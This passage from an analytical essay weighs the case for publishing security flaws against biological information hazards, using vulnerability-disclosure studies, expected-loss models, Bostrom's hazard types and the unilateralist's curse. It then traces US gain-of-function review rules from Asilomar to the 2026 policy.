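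The solution must also reach the people at risk. The owner of a website can fix it for every visitor at once, but locks have to be replaced one door at a time. Habits can be even harder to change. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which few would want to give up.

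Nearly every factor favors disclosure in software. Makers can often write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically, and new flaws appear so steadily that attackers are likely to find some of them unaided. Shevlane and Dafoe overstate the case when they say that patches fully resolve the vulnerability, since many first attempts are incomplete, but software still compares well with other fields. In biology, by contrast, there is still no vaccine against HIV after decades of work. The case for disclosure is weaker still in nuclear engineering, because a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

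Kaufman's reasons for caution in biology are that there is no vendor, no quick fix and no cheap protection. These all concern the defenders' half of this framework. The attackers' half could weigh against caution, because if the people capable of using a biological weakness already know about it, keeping quiet achieves little even when no fix exists.

Shevlane and Dafoe don't weight their factors, so two people can go through the whole list and reach opposite answers. They also consider only the security benefits of openness. They acknowledge that publication might be worthwhile even where it makes misuse somewhat more likely, and in biology the benefits they leave out include most of medicine.

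### The locks of 2003

People still disagree about whether Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T Labs, was right to publish a weakness in the locks that offices and apartment blocks use so that one master key opens every door. In *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability*, Blaze (2003) reported that anyone with an ordinary key to one of the doors could make the master key, with little skill and without leaving evidence. He knew of no simple and complete remedy except to stop using master keys.

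Blaze privately told lock specialists, the police and security researchers about the method for some months. He published it in January 2003, after seeing signs that it was circulating among criminals, because he judged that a warning would now do more good than harm. *The New York Times* ran the story on the front page of its business section.

Locksmiths were furious when Matt Blaze published a method for copying master keys. In *Keep it secret, stupid!* (2003), Blaze wrote that most of their letters called the method both common knowledge and much too dangerous to publish. Sassaman (2003), in *Master Key Copying Revealed (Matt Blaze of ATT Labs)*, reported a more considered view from the trade, that customers are not the best judges of the threats they face.

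Shevlane and Dafoe treat the lock weakness as costly to fix, since someone would have to visit every affected building in the world. People had told Blaze that the industry had known about the weakness for more than fifty years and had warned nobody. Lock designs that resist the attack existed but sold poorly, which he blamed on customers not knowing why they might need one.

Both views can be correct, because they concern different locks. Publication immediately exposed the locks already installed in 2003, and it could improve only those bought later. The harm was probably smaller than the locksmiths feared, since burglars and curious students had been sharing the method for years. Tenants and employees who could follow instructions but had never heard of the method gained the most. Comparing the number of break-ins before and after publication would settle the matter, but these break-ins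 are very hard to count because the attack leaves no evidence.

The weakness in locks was kept quiet for fifty years, and by Blaze's account the lock industry did nothing in that time to change its products. Biological weaknesses that are kept secret could go unfixed in the same way.

### One sum for both fields

Schneier measured harm as the area under a curve of danger over time. If the curve is flattened into a rectangle, the area is easy to work out:

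expected loss = r × t × L

Here r is the number of attacks per year that use the weakness, t is the number of years it stays open, and L is the average loss per attack. Publication usually raises r, because more attackers know, and lowers t, because defenders hurry. It reduces the expected loss when

r(published) × t(published) < r(secret) × t(secret)

The figures in this table are invented to show how the comparison works.

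| Weakness | Handling | Attacks per year (r) | Years open (t) | Expected attacks (r × t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | Secret | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Software flaw | Published | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Pathogen weakness | Secret | 0.001 | 20 | 0.02 |
| Pathogen weakness | Published | 0.005 | 15 | 0.075 |

Publishing the software flaw makes attacks 20 times as frequent but gets the flaw fixed 50 times as fast, so the expected number of attacks falls by more than half. Publishing the pathogen weakness makes attacks only five times as frequent, but the remedy is so slow that the weakness still lasts three-quarters as long as it would without publication, and the expected number of attacks almost quadruples.

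The loss per attack, L, multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels, so the better choice is the same whether an attack kills ten people or ten million. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly say that greater potential harm amplifies the security effects of disclosure, whether good or bad. In this model, the deadliness of pathogens is therefore not enough to justify silence about them. Silence is better here because the remedy is slow. With the invented figures, publishing the pathogen weakness would be better if a countermeasure could protect everyone in less than four years, because 0.005 × 4 = 0.02.

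L cancels only if it is the same in both cases and if a loss a thousand times as large is exactly a thousand times as bad. Publication might reduce L, for example if hospitals used the warning to prepare. The second condition is doubtful for losses that a society could not recover from.

Suppose an embargo keeps the software flaw secret for three months while the maker writes a patch, and attackers then have 0.05 years before most users have installed it. At 0.1 attacks a year during the embargo and 2 a year afterwards, the expected number of attacks is 0.1 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.125, which is lower than with either permanent secrecy or immediate publication. The improvement comes entirely from the maker's work during those three months. A biologist who tells nobody, or tells only people who can't develop a countermeasure, gets no such benefit from waiting.

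The software result depends heavily on the first number in the table, and so on how often someone else finds the same flaw. If attackers would use the secret flaw only once in a hundred years instead of once in ten, secrecy would give 0.05 expected attacks, while publication would still give 0.2.

### How often two people find the same flaw

In 2004 Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, argued that they seldom do, and that finding and publishing flaws might therefore do more harm than good. He imagined a researcher who is the first person anywhere to find a flaw. If the researcher reports it, the maker releases a patch, attackers learn of the flaw from the patch, and users who are slow to install it suffer attacks at a cost C(public). If the researcher says nothing, there may never be any attacks. But if an attacker finds the flaw too, users first suffer a period of secret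 attacks, at a cost C(private), and then the public ones as well. With p as the probability of rediscovery, reporting the flaw reduces the expected cost only if

p × (C(private) + C(public)) > C(public)

If the secret attacks do as much damage as the public ones, disclosure reduces the expected damage only when p, the probability that someone else rediscovers the weakness, exceeds one half. Rescorla tilted the model towards disclosure by assuming that every rediscovery is by an attacker.

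To estimate p, he assumed that people find flaws in random order, which means a given flaw is unlikely to be found again if the program has many. He looked for signs that programs were running out of flaws by counting discoveries in one version each of Windows, Solaris, FreeBSD and Red Hat Linux, and by examining the ages of 1,391 flaws found between 1997 and 2002. The rate of discovery showed no clear decline in the four programs. Even on the more optimistic reading of the ages, half of any set of flaws would still be undiscovered after about two and a half years. A 2004 post on the blog Freedom to Tinker called this plausible, citing its author's rule of thumb of one serious security bug per 3,000 lines of code, or thousands in a large product.

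Practitioners disliked the assumption that bugs are found in random order. One wrote to Rescorla on a cryptography mailing list that, in his experience, the bugs he found were the ones others were likely to find. Rescorla (2004) conceded that rediscovery was an open question that few had studied.

Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, pointed out that the database Rescorla used often recorded the wrong starting date for a flaw, could be wrong by months about when someone found it, and omitted many flaws. Ozment dated the flaws in one version of the operating system OpenBSD more carefully and found signs that the supply of flaws was shrinking, though he called the result inconclusive. He also used patch announcements to show that people were independently finding the same flaws in Microsoft products within fairly short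 periods.

*Milk or Wine*, a larger study of OpenBSD by Ozment and Schechter, followed a year later and covered fifteen versions over seven and a half years. Of the flaws reported in that time, 62% were already in the code when the study began, and the rate of reports about that old code was falling. The decline started later and was slower than Ozment had first estimated. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years, added nine years of Firefox, and found that both had become more secure. It did not find that today's developers necessarily write safer code. These results answer Rescorla's claim that finding flaws makes no measurable difference, but they don't show that the same holds for an ordinary product, because OpenBSD's developers care more about security than most.

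Two groups published direct estimates of rediscovery in 2017. The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, studied a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders find about 5.7% of such a stockpile in a year. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used more than 2,600 vulnerabilities and put the overall rate at 12.7%, from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android. Lawfare's *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* explains that the figures differ because the two groups asked different questions. RAND asked how long a secret stockpile like an intelligence agency's stays secret, while Herr's group asked how often a second party finds a given flaw. People who build stockpiles probably also prefer flaws that are hard to find, which would lower RAND's figure.

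Neither rate satisfies Rescorla's inequality easily. At 12.7%, secret attacks would have to do about seven times as much damage as public ones for reporting a flaw to be worthwhile. That condition was hard to meet in 2004, when users took months to install patches. It is easier to meet for a product that updates itself, because C(public) is smaller. If public attacks do a tenth as much damage as secret ones, a rediscovery rate just over 9% is enough.

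Herr and colleagues found that more than 60% of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android happened in the month after the first finder disclosed the flaw, probably because researchers learn of a new technique at the same time and look in the same places. If so, most of the risk of rediscovery during a 90-day embargo falls in the early weeks, and a flaw that no one else has found by then is safer to keep secret than the average rediscovery rate suggests.

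Automated tools may increase the overlap between the flaws that attackers and defenders find. A 2026 Hacker News post quotes a claim that an OpenAI security tool independently identified code matching four of six flaws later fixed in dnsmasq, a small networking program. This is a second-hand claim about one program. But if attackers and defenders run similar tools on the same code, attacks on undisclosed flaws will become more common, and the case for keeping a flaw secret will weaken.

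### When the attacks come

In 2012, Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras searched antivirus records from 11 million computers and found 18 flaws that attackers had used for an average of 312 days before anyone disclosed them. After disclosure, the number of attacks grew by as much as 100,000 times.

An increase of that size would outweigh any plausible saving in time, so publication would look much worse than secrecy on a count of attacks alone. But the figure is the top of the range, and many of the later attacks presumably failed against patched computers. Secret attacks also tend to hit more valuable targets, as Rescorla noted, so L does not cancel exactly. A few dozen break-ins at ministries and banks could do more harm than thousands of infected home computers. Rescorla added that valuable targets are exposed after publication too, since even they can take days or weeks to install a fix.

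How much a finder publishes also matters. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) found that attacks on fully disclosed flaws spread faster and further than attacks on flaws disclosed through a more limited channel. The security research firm Cyentia found that attacks appeared about 47 days earlier when someone had released an exploit early. It suggested that the exploit may have given attackers a head start, or may have helped defenders write the detection rules that revealed attacks already under way. The second explanation, a version of Aitel's point about the stolen chair, affects every study that counts only detected attacks.

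Attackers now often exploit a flaw before the public knows about it. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, reported that almost a third of the flaws it newly listed as exploited in the first half of 2025 showed signs of attack on or before the day they were published. The list leaves out the many published flaws that nobody attacks, so it is a poor guide to the risk of publishing an average one. But when a flaw is already under attack, there is no secret left to protect and only the time to a fix matters, which justifies Project Zero's much shorter deadline for such flaws.

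Deliberate biological attacks have been too rare for records like these to supply the figures in the pathogen rows. Those figures have to be judgements, and small differences between them can reverse the answer. For example, if the estimated rate of attacks from a secret weakness is 0.004 a year rather than 0.001, secrecy leads to 0.08 expected attacks over 20 years, slightly more than the 0.075 expected after publication.

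## How possible mass casualties change the decision

The loss per attack, L, cancelled out of the expected-loss model because the model counted only attacks. Openness also has the wider benefits that Shevlane and Dafoe set aside, such as economic growth, faster science and more civilian control over research. If B stands for the value of these benefits, publication is worthwhile when

B > (increase in expected attacks) × L

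With the invented figures for the pathogen weakness, publication raises the expected number of attacks from 0.02 to 0.075, an increase of 0.055. If B is $10 million, publication is worthwhile as long as an attack costs less than about $180 million. For the software flaw, publication reduces the number of attacks, so it is worthwhile at any value of L, even if B is zero. The possible death toll therefore matters most when publication helps attackers more than defenders but also does other good, which is true of much of the disputed research on viruses.

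### What the worst cases have cost

In 2017 two self-spreading programs, WannaCry and NotPetya, locked or wiped computers around the world. The White House put the damage from NotPetya at more than $10 billion. The National Audit Office estimated that WannaCry led England's health service to cancel about 19,000 appointments. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, has probably killed people. The economists McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay estimated that attacks on US hospitals between 2016 and 2021 killed 42 to 67 patients on Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older people.

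The World Health Organization attributes about 15 million excess deaths to Covid-19 in 2020 and 2021. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed at least 50 million people, according to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018). Even if ransomware had killed a hundred times as many hospital patients as the economists estimated, the Covid-19 toll for those two years would be more than 2,000 times as large.

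Lewis and colleagues worry that a future pandemic could be deadlier still. Of 860 people with confirmed H5N1 bird flu since 2003, 454 (about 53%) died, while the fatality rate usually given for the 1918 virus is 2.5%. Neither rate is reliable. Doctors probably miss many mild cases of H5N1, and if the 1918 virus killed 50 million people at a rate of 2.5%, it would have infected 2 billion, more than the world's population at the time.

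Neither pandemic was a deliberate attack. The anthrax letters of 2001, the best-known biological attack in the United States, killed five people. The fear of mass deaths from misused biology is therefore based on natural pandemics and a judgement that someone could one day cause something similar on purpose.

### Mistakes that nobody can take back

The computer security community arrived at its disclosure deadlines by trial and error. Biologists can't develop a policy for pandemic agents this way, because the first serious mistake might kill millions of people.

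They have to rely on estimates instead, and the errors don't balance out. Lewis and colleagues argue that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating it has worse consequences than overestimating it. Suppose a researcher's best guess is that publication would cause 1,000 deaths, but the true figure is equally likely to be ten times higher or ten times lower. The average of 10,000 and 100 is 5,050, about five times the best guess. The same calculation applies to deaths that secrecy might cause, if those are just as uncertain. Such wide uncertainty also makes any information that narrows the range very valuable.

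A researcher can publish later but can't withdraw knowledge once it is published, so waiting is valuable even when the expected benefit of publishing exceeds the expected harm. Suppose publication has a 90% chance of doing 1 unit of good and a 10% chance of doing 5 units of harm. Publishing now is worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, which is better than permanent silence. If a year of study would reveal which case is true, but the delay would lose a fifth of the benefit, waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the possible harm is 20 units, publishing now is worth −1.1, while waiting is still worth 0.72. But waiting is useful only if someone does the study and no attacker finds the weakness first.

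In *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions* (2024), Bakerlee and Alexanian give students on an introductory pandemics course a similar example. They imagine a weapon design that accounts for 5% of the risk of biological catastrophe over 30 years and will become widely known in ten years anyway. Revealing it today would lengthen the exposure from 20 years to 30, which they calculate could add 2.5 percentage points to the total risk. That figure is correct only if the design itself has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the total risk from all biological threats is 10%, the design accounts for half a percentage point, and early disclosure adds a quarter of a point. They also assume that nobody uses the extra ten years to prepare a defence.

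A single release of a contagious virus could do most of the possible harm, because the virus spreads by itself. By contrast, each criminal who learns of a flaw in a bank's software can commit further thefts, but the bank can stop them by fixing the flaw. The risk of publishing a method for releasing such a virus therefore depends largely on the chance that at least one person uses it successfully. If 1,000 people could use the method, and each independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying and succeeding, that chance is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5%.

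The number of capable people is therefore crucial. Lewis and colleagues would let easily discovered information circulate if the likely attackers are few and highly skilled, but not necessarily if they are many and unskilled.

### Data, ideas and attention

The term "information hazard" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, classified the ways in which true information can cause harm, beginning with how it travels:

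- **Data hazard.** Specific data create the risk, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
- **Idea hazard.** A general idea is enough for someone with the right training, who can work out the details. Sometimes it is enough to learn that a thing is possible.
- **Attention hazard.** The facts are already public, but discussing them shows an adversary which of countless options is the most promising.
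- **Template hazard.** People copy a bad example, such as a harmful role model.
- **Signaling hazard.** Communicating reveals something about the sender. Serious academics may avoid a subject that attracts cranks, for fear of looking like cranks themselves.
- **Evocation hazard.** A vivid account triggers a harmful state of mind that a dry account would not.

He also classified hazards by their effects, which range from strengthening an enemy to spoiling the end of a film. A development hazard arises when progress in a field gives people dangerous abilities, even if no particular rival is ready to use them. His examples include advances in biotechnology.

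The first three kinds of hazard call for different precautions. A biologist can withhold a sequence and still publish the finding, much as CERT/CC once published flaws without exploits. This doesn't reduce an idea hazard, because the finding itself is the hazard. Attention hazards are even harder to guard against, because a warning is meant to draw attention to the danger, and trying to suppress the information may draw attention to it too. Bostrom's example of failed suppression is *Spycatcher*, a book he calls rather dull, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

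Bostrom thought the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, and he did not conclude that secrecy is generally wise. He also thought societies may still invest too little in knowledge, even after allowing for the harm. People can also put less effort into discovering certain things. He ended with two possible policies and did not choose between them. One would let outsiders help decide which fields to promote and which to impede, because scholars are biased in favour of their own. The other would keep an uncompromising commitment to free inquiry, because convenient exceptions could destroy fragile habits of truthfulness.

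Lewis and colleagues applied these ideas to biology. They argue that the right choice depends on who might use the information, so they reject a single scale from openness to secrecy. They recommend considering the hazard before the work starts, then asking how much the result would add to what is already available. When an attack requires several pieces of knowledge, the piece hardest to discover is the most dangerous to reveal. A result may also become more dangerous as laboratory techniques get cheaper.

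They then advise disclosing in whatever way gives defenders the greatest advantage over attackers. The options between silence and publication include checking who receives the information and leaving out any discussion of misuse.

The worst case also affects their judgement. They think a new botulinum toxin could at most be a weapon of terror, so they lean towards at least limited disclosure. A mousepox virus that killed vaccinated mice raised the possibility of vaccine-resistant smallpox, and they suggest that the arguments for disclosure may have to be stronger in that case. Since scale alone doesn't favour silence, the reason for requiring stronger arguments has to be that the outcome is uncertain and publication can't be undone.

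### Ten honest groups

Even if every researcher weighs these things conscientiously, dangerous findings may come out too often. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why. Imagine that ten research groups independently make the same discovery, that publishing it would do more harm than good, and that each group has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding the opposite. All ten stay silent with a probability of 0.9^10, about 35%. The chance that at least one publishes is

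1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

or, for N groups that each have a probability p of making the mistake, 1 − (1 − p)^N. With 20 groups it is 88%. No one in the example is selfish or reckless, and the groups aren't biased on average. The most optimistic group simply decides for everyone. The opposite mistake matters less, because if publication would be beneficial and one group is too cautious, another will probably publish.

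In the full model, each group's estimate is the true value of publishing plus a random error. If the harm equals one standard deviation of the error, each group has about a 16% chance of thinking publication beneficial, and with four groups the chance of a mistaken publication is about 50%. The problem is smaller for obviously terrible findings, because fewer people misjudge them, and when groups tend to make the same errors. If all ten groups have read the same papers and always reach the same conclusion, the chance of a mistake is the same 10% as for one group.

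Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the bias. The groups could first pool their evidence, but they may not know of one another, and describing the result to the others may itself be the disclosure in dispute.

A group can also allow for the other groups' decisions without talking to them. Its decision to publish matters only if all the others have decided not to, so it should judge the likely benefit of publication as if it were the most optimistic group. Careful bidders at auctions make a similar allowance, because the winner is often the person who overestimated most. In one version of the model, each of four groups should publish only if its estimate of the benefit exceeds one standard deviation of the error. The chance that the harmful finding in the four-group example is published then falls from about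 50% to about 9%, while a finding as beneficial as that one is harmful still has a 94% chance of publication.

Finally, groups can keep their own opinions but let someone else decide. They could follow the law or a journal's review procedure, hold a vote, or imagine how a vote would go. If ten groups each have an independent 10% chance of error, a majority will be wrong in only about one in 7,000 cases. Bakerlee and Alexanian ask newcomers to consult others, ideally senior people, before publishing even a blog post on catastrophic biological risks. They write that even if 24 people have kept an idea to themselves, the 25th can spread it irreversibly.

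Consultation can also lead researchers to withhold too much. If every member of a group can veto publication, the most pessimistic member decides, and the same formula gives the chance of wrongly suppressing a useful result. Something like this seems to have happened when Twist Bioscience, which makes DNA to order, and Microsoft wrote up a pilot project. According to the US National Academies, James Diggans said the review had shown that the reviewers least tolerant of risk can have outsized influence, because authors remove information until everyone is satisfied.

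The main objection to deferring to the group is that much progress has come from people who refused to. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful rebels better than unsuccessful ones, and that a vote including outsiders might have supported Ellsberg. They also suggest that defiance may have done good in the past because people were otherwise far too obedient.

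That last reply limits where the proposal applies, because telling people to conform makes the problem worse in a community that already discourages independent action. The principle therefore suits academic biology, where careers depend on publication, better than the cautious part of biosecurity, where people already face pressure to say nothing. Lewis and colleagues note that withheld papers seldom help academics get tenure.

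It is also unclear who should vote. Restricting the vote to those able to act may favour action, since people who thought the work was a bad idea never acquired the ability. Voting also doesn't correct a mistake that everyone shares. On Blaze's account, for example, the lock trade agreed for fifty years to say nothing about master keys.

### Precaution against precaution

The precautionary principle is a family of rules about acting before there is proof of harm. Under the weak version, found in the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection, but they still have to weigh costs and benefits. The strong version, found in the Wingspread Statement of 1998, requires precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and places the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed.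 Under this version, a virologist would have to show that an experiment was safe before doing it.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids everything, including precautions, because every course of action carries some risk. The H5N1 research is a good example. Publishing the mutations that helped the virus spread between mammals might help someone make a weapon, but withholding them might keep health officials from recognising a dangerous natural strain in time. Lewis and colleagues suggest treating nature as one of the bad actors in this case.

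Sunstein himself accepted a narrower rule for catastrophes, under which people who can't estimate the probabilities may sometimes choose the option with the least bad worst case. In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner added the conditions that the decision-makers care little about what they give up by playing safe and that the alternatives could lead to outcomes they cannot accept. The philosopher Daniel Steel required a precaution to pass the same test as the activity it restricts.

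These replies would justify forbidding an experiment that offers little knowledge and might cause a pandemic. They are less useful for H5N1, because a pandemic is the worst case whether or not the researchers publish, and missing a warning would be a serious loss. Someone still has to judge whether a pandemic is more likely with publication or without it.

### The al-Qaeda message

The usual evidence that warnings attract attackers is a 1999 message from Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda. Bakerlee and Alexanian quote him telling a colleague that the group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemy was "repeatedly expressing concerns that they can be produced simply". Lewis and colleagues, relying on a 2002 *New Yorker* article, also write that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its programme.

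The message is unusually direct evidence, since people planning attacks rarely explain where they got the idea. But it is one man's account, written to a colleague he may have wanted to persuade. Even if the group first noticed these weapons the way he said, al-Qaeda might have become interested in them anyway, because the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had tried to make biological weapons several years earlier and its attempts were public knowledge by 1999. No list exists of the groups that heard the same warnings and did nothing, so it isn't possible to estimate from the message how often warnings have this effect.

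The claim that caught al-Zawahiri's attention, that the weapons were simple to make, was also very general. Withholding technical data would not have prevented this attention hazard. One specialist in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers*, a set of interviews with biosecurity experts, thinks exciting stories about garage-built plagues inspire attackers far more than accurate descriptions of the expense, delays and likelihood of getting caught. Al-Qaeda never carried out a biological attack, which is at least consistent with that view. Another specialist worries that merely acknowledging that such harm is possible could encourage attackers, and would speak publicly only when absolutely necessary.

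Lewis and colleagues give an older example. When Western powers renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan took this as a sign that the weapons were useful and began its own programme. If this case counts against public warnings, it also counts against treaties. The al-Qaeda message is a reason to be careful about tone and about claims that an attack would be easy, but it is weak evidence that people should avoid public warnings altogether.

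### What secrecy costs

Secrecy can leave people less prepared for the danger they are worried about. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently couldn't neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence, and the journal agreed because there was no known antidote. Lewis and colleagues point out that this also limited how many groups could develop one. When other laboratories eventually obtained the strain, they found that an existing antitoxin worked, which the secrecy had made harder to discover.

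Secrecy can also protect risky work from criticism, because people who haven't heard about an experiment can't object to it. In the post *Bioinfohazards*, Crawford, Adamson and Ladish describe a graduate student in the early 1970s who told others about her laboratory's plan to combine genetic material from a virus and bacteria. An outsider's objections made the researchers consider dangers that they had not thought through.

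People in biosecurity complain most about priorities they can't check. One expert interviewed by 80,000 Hours had found it surprisingly hard even to define the problem, because colleagues wouldn't describe it. Another suspected that other people were severely mistaken about the main threats but had no way to identify the mistakes. *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a researcher who had seen newcomers settle on a few approved projects, such as protective equipment, without exploring others.

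The post estimates that high-grade powered respirators for 1% of the world's population would cost $40 billion and last about five years, or $8 billion a year before storage costs. A government would reasonably want to know which threats justify that expense, and advocates who can't say look untrustworthy. A commenter replied that natural pandemics and laboratory accidents are enough to justify most of these policies, so advocates rarely need to discuss engineered weapons. That argument works for ordinary masks, but less well for a very large stockpile meant mainly to protect against something worse than nature has produced.

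When only a few people know the reasons for a policy, everyone else has to trust them. The post's author, whose research was funded by the large grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote that the organisation effectively controlled efforts to build the biosecurity community, and that its staff were especially cautious and had little time to explain their reasoning. One of 80,000 Hours' experts said that a small number of people had used information hazards to gain a great deal of power. The expert liked most of them but did not trust them on subjects that outsiders couldn't check, having seen them make too many errors on subjects that outsiders could check. Bostrom quotes a similar warning from Arthur Kantrowitz that government insiders use access to secrets to advance their own careers.

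Gregory Lewis, the first author of the 2018 paper, answered some of these complaints in the comments on *Bioinfohazards*. He wrote that the main reason for discretion is often political rather than concern about information hazards, since biosecurity is a sensitive subject that involves powerful interests, and a clumsy public proposal can turn officials against a good idea. This is a plausible defence of tact, but it makes it harder to cite the danger of an attack as the justification for silence.

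Some specialists want clearer procedures. One expert told 80,000 Hours that government contractors have rules for classifying a dangerous discovery, while academics often have no safe way to pass one to somebody who can act on it. The forum post suggests a telephone hotline and a closed discussion forum. In the RAND working paper *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) ask researchers to score a finding from one to five for probability and for impact. The combined score places the work in one of four categories, from no risk to critical risk, with advice ranging from publishing freely to stopping the project.

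Such scores are still judgements, and two careful people may score the same finding very differently. But scoring leaves a written record, which Atanda and colleagues want an independent body to review, so someone outside the project has a specific number to dispute.

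## Review before an experiment begins

Atanda and colleagues' scoring scheme can end with advice to stop a project, which has no counterpart in coordinated disclosure. Biologists have a reason to step in that early, since a virus with new properties may exist only because a laboratory made it, whereas a flaw in Chrome is already in the browser when a researcher finds it. Once the virus exists, an accident could release it even if nobody publishes the work, and the people who made it know how to make it again.

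Stopping the experiment avoids both dangers, but then nobody learns what it would have shown. Reviewers have to guess the experiment's benefit from the proposal alone. The case for stopping is weaker if the same virus is likely to evolve in nature, because the experiment may then give early warning of it.

The risk of an accident is just as hard to estimate. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the physician Thomas Inglesby used records of laboratory infections to estimate that research making flu viruses more transmissible has a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic for each year that one laboratory does it. If ten laboratories did it for ten years, the total chance would be about 1% to 10%. Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory had done some of the disputed research on H5N1 bird flu, replied that with his precautions such an accident would happen less than once in 33 billion years.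 The two estimates differ by a factor of more than a million, so a review panel has no agreed figure to use.

### From Asilomar to the 2024 rules

The graduate student whose plans alarmed an outsider in the early 1970s worked for Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They worried that bacteria might acquire resistance to antibiotics, the ability to make toxins, or genes from tumour viruses.

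The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. For riskier experiments, researchers would use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, and a few experiments would have to wait. NIH turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976 and made following them a condition of its grants. It is now preparing to replace the guidelines, and its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes rules for all biohazards, with less paperwork for low-risk research.

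The organisers of Asilomar, the usual example of scientists restraining themselves, left biological weapons off the agenda. The precautions were meant to stop organisms from escaping by accident, and they offer little protection against someone who wants to release one. The omission looks worse in hindsight because the Soviet Union was secretly expanding its weapons programme at the time, despite signing the 1972 treaty that banned biological weapons.

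In 2004, a committee of the US National Research Council under the geneticist Gerald Fink addressed the deliberate misuse of biological research. The Fink report named seven classes of experiment that deserved review before they began, such as those that would make a vaccine ineffective or help a pathogen spread more easily. It recommended that the biosafety committees that had grown out of Asilomar do the first review, and it relied mainly on scientists to govern themselves. The government then set up an advisory board on biosecurity but issued no general rules on such research until 2012, after the H5N1 dispute had begun.

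| US rules | Research covered | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| 2012, extended to institutions in 2014 | Any of seven effects, with any of 15 listed agents | Review and a plan to reduce the risk |
| 2017 | Making a potential pandemic pathogen more transmissible or more harmful | Review by a panel of the funding department before it pays |
| 2024 | A much longer list of agents, and pathogens that research might make capable of causing a pandemic | Review by the institution and the funder, with an extra stage for the second group |
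| 2026 | Any of seven outcomes, with any harmful biological agent | No federal money for dangerous work, and independent review of borderline work |

The review panel that the health department set up under the 2017 rules worked largely in secret. Even the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, did not receive the members' names, according to *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*, an article from U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group critical of gain-of-function research. The panel's chairman, Chris Hassell, explained the secrecy by saying that NIH staff had received threats. In January 2026, GAO's *High Risk Research* said that experiments that modify pathogens have advanced knowledge of how they infect people, spread and cause disease, but it still urged the department to tell the public more about how it assesses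 and reduces the risks.

The 2024 rules were unusually well received. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that they would send more studies to special review, though fewer than an earlier proposal would have. Zimmer and Mueller (2024), writing in *The New York Times*, found that people on both sides of the argument approved. Lipsitch, a longtime critic of government policy, gave the rules an A minus, marking them down for secrecy. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins, was fairly positive but said their success would depend on how officials interpreted them.

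On 5 May 2025, the day before the rules were due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until the policy was replaced. The order called for a replacement within 120 days, but it took more than 14 months. The University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025) reproduces the definition of this research that NIH used from June 2025, which covered research that could cause disease by making an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible.

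### A proposal under the 2026 policy

The United States Government kept almost the same seven effects that it had listed in 2012. Under the new policy they are:

1. making a biological agent more harmful;
2. disrupting immunity to it or the effectiveness of a vaccine;
3. making it resist treatment or evade detection;
4. making it more stable or easier to spread;
5. changing which species or tissues it can infect;
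6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

The main change is the removal of the list of named agents. A biological agent can now be any microorganism or infectious material, or any component of either, that can harm a living thing, spoil food, water or equipment, or damage natural resources. The definition also requires serious consequences for society, which range from overwhelmed hospitals to lost agricultural trade and can include an information hazard. On a natural reading, a project could meet this requirement because of what it would teach people, even if no agent could escape.

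Suppose a university laboratory wants federal money to find out why a bat virus infects the cells of some animals but not others. The lead researcher first compares the plan with the seven outcomes. She does not intend to widen the range of animals the virus can infect, but the work might do so. If that risk is substantial, the project is dangerous research and no federal agency may pay for it. If there is only a potential for that outcome, the agency may fund the project after a review. In the policy, "potential" means a "non-trivial likelihood" according to relevant experts, which excludes results they think possible but highly unlikely. The policy gives no percentage and doesn't define "substantial risk".

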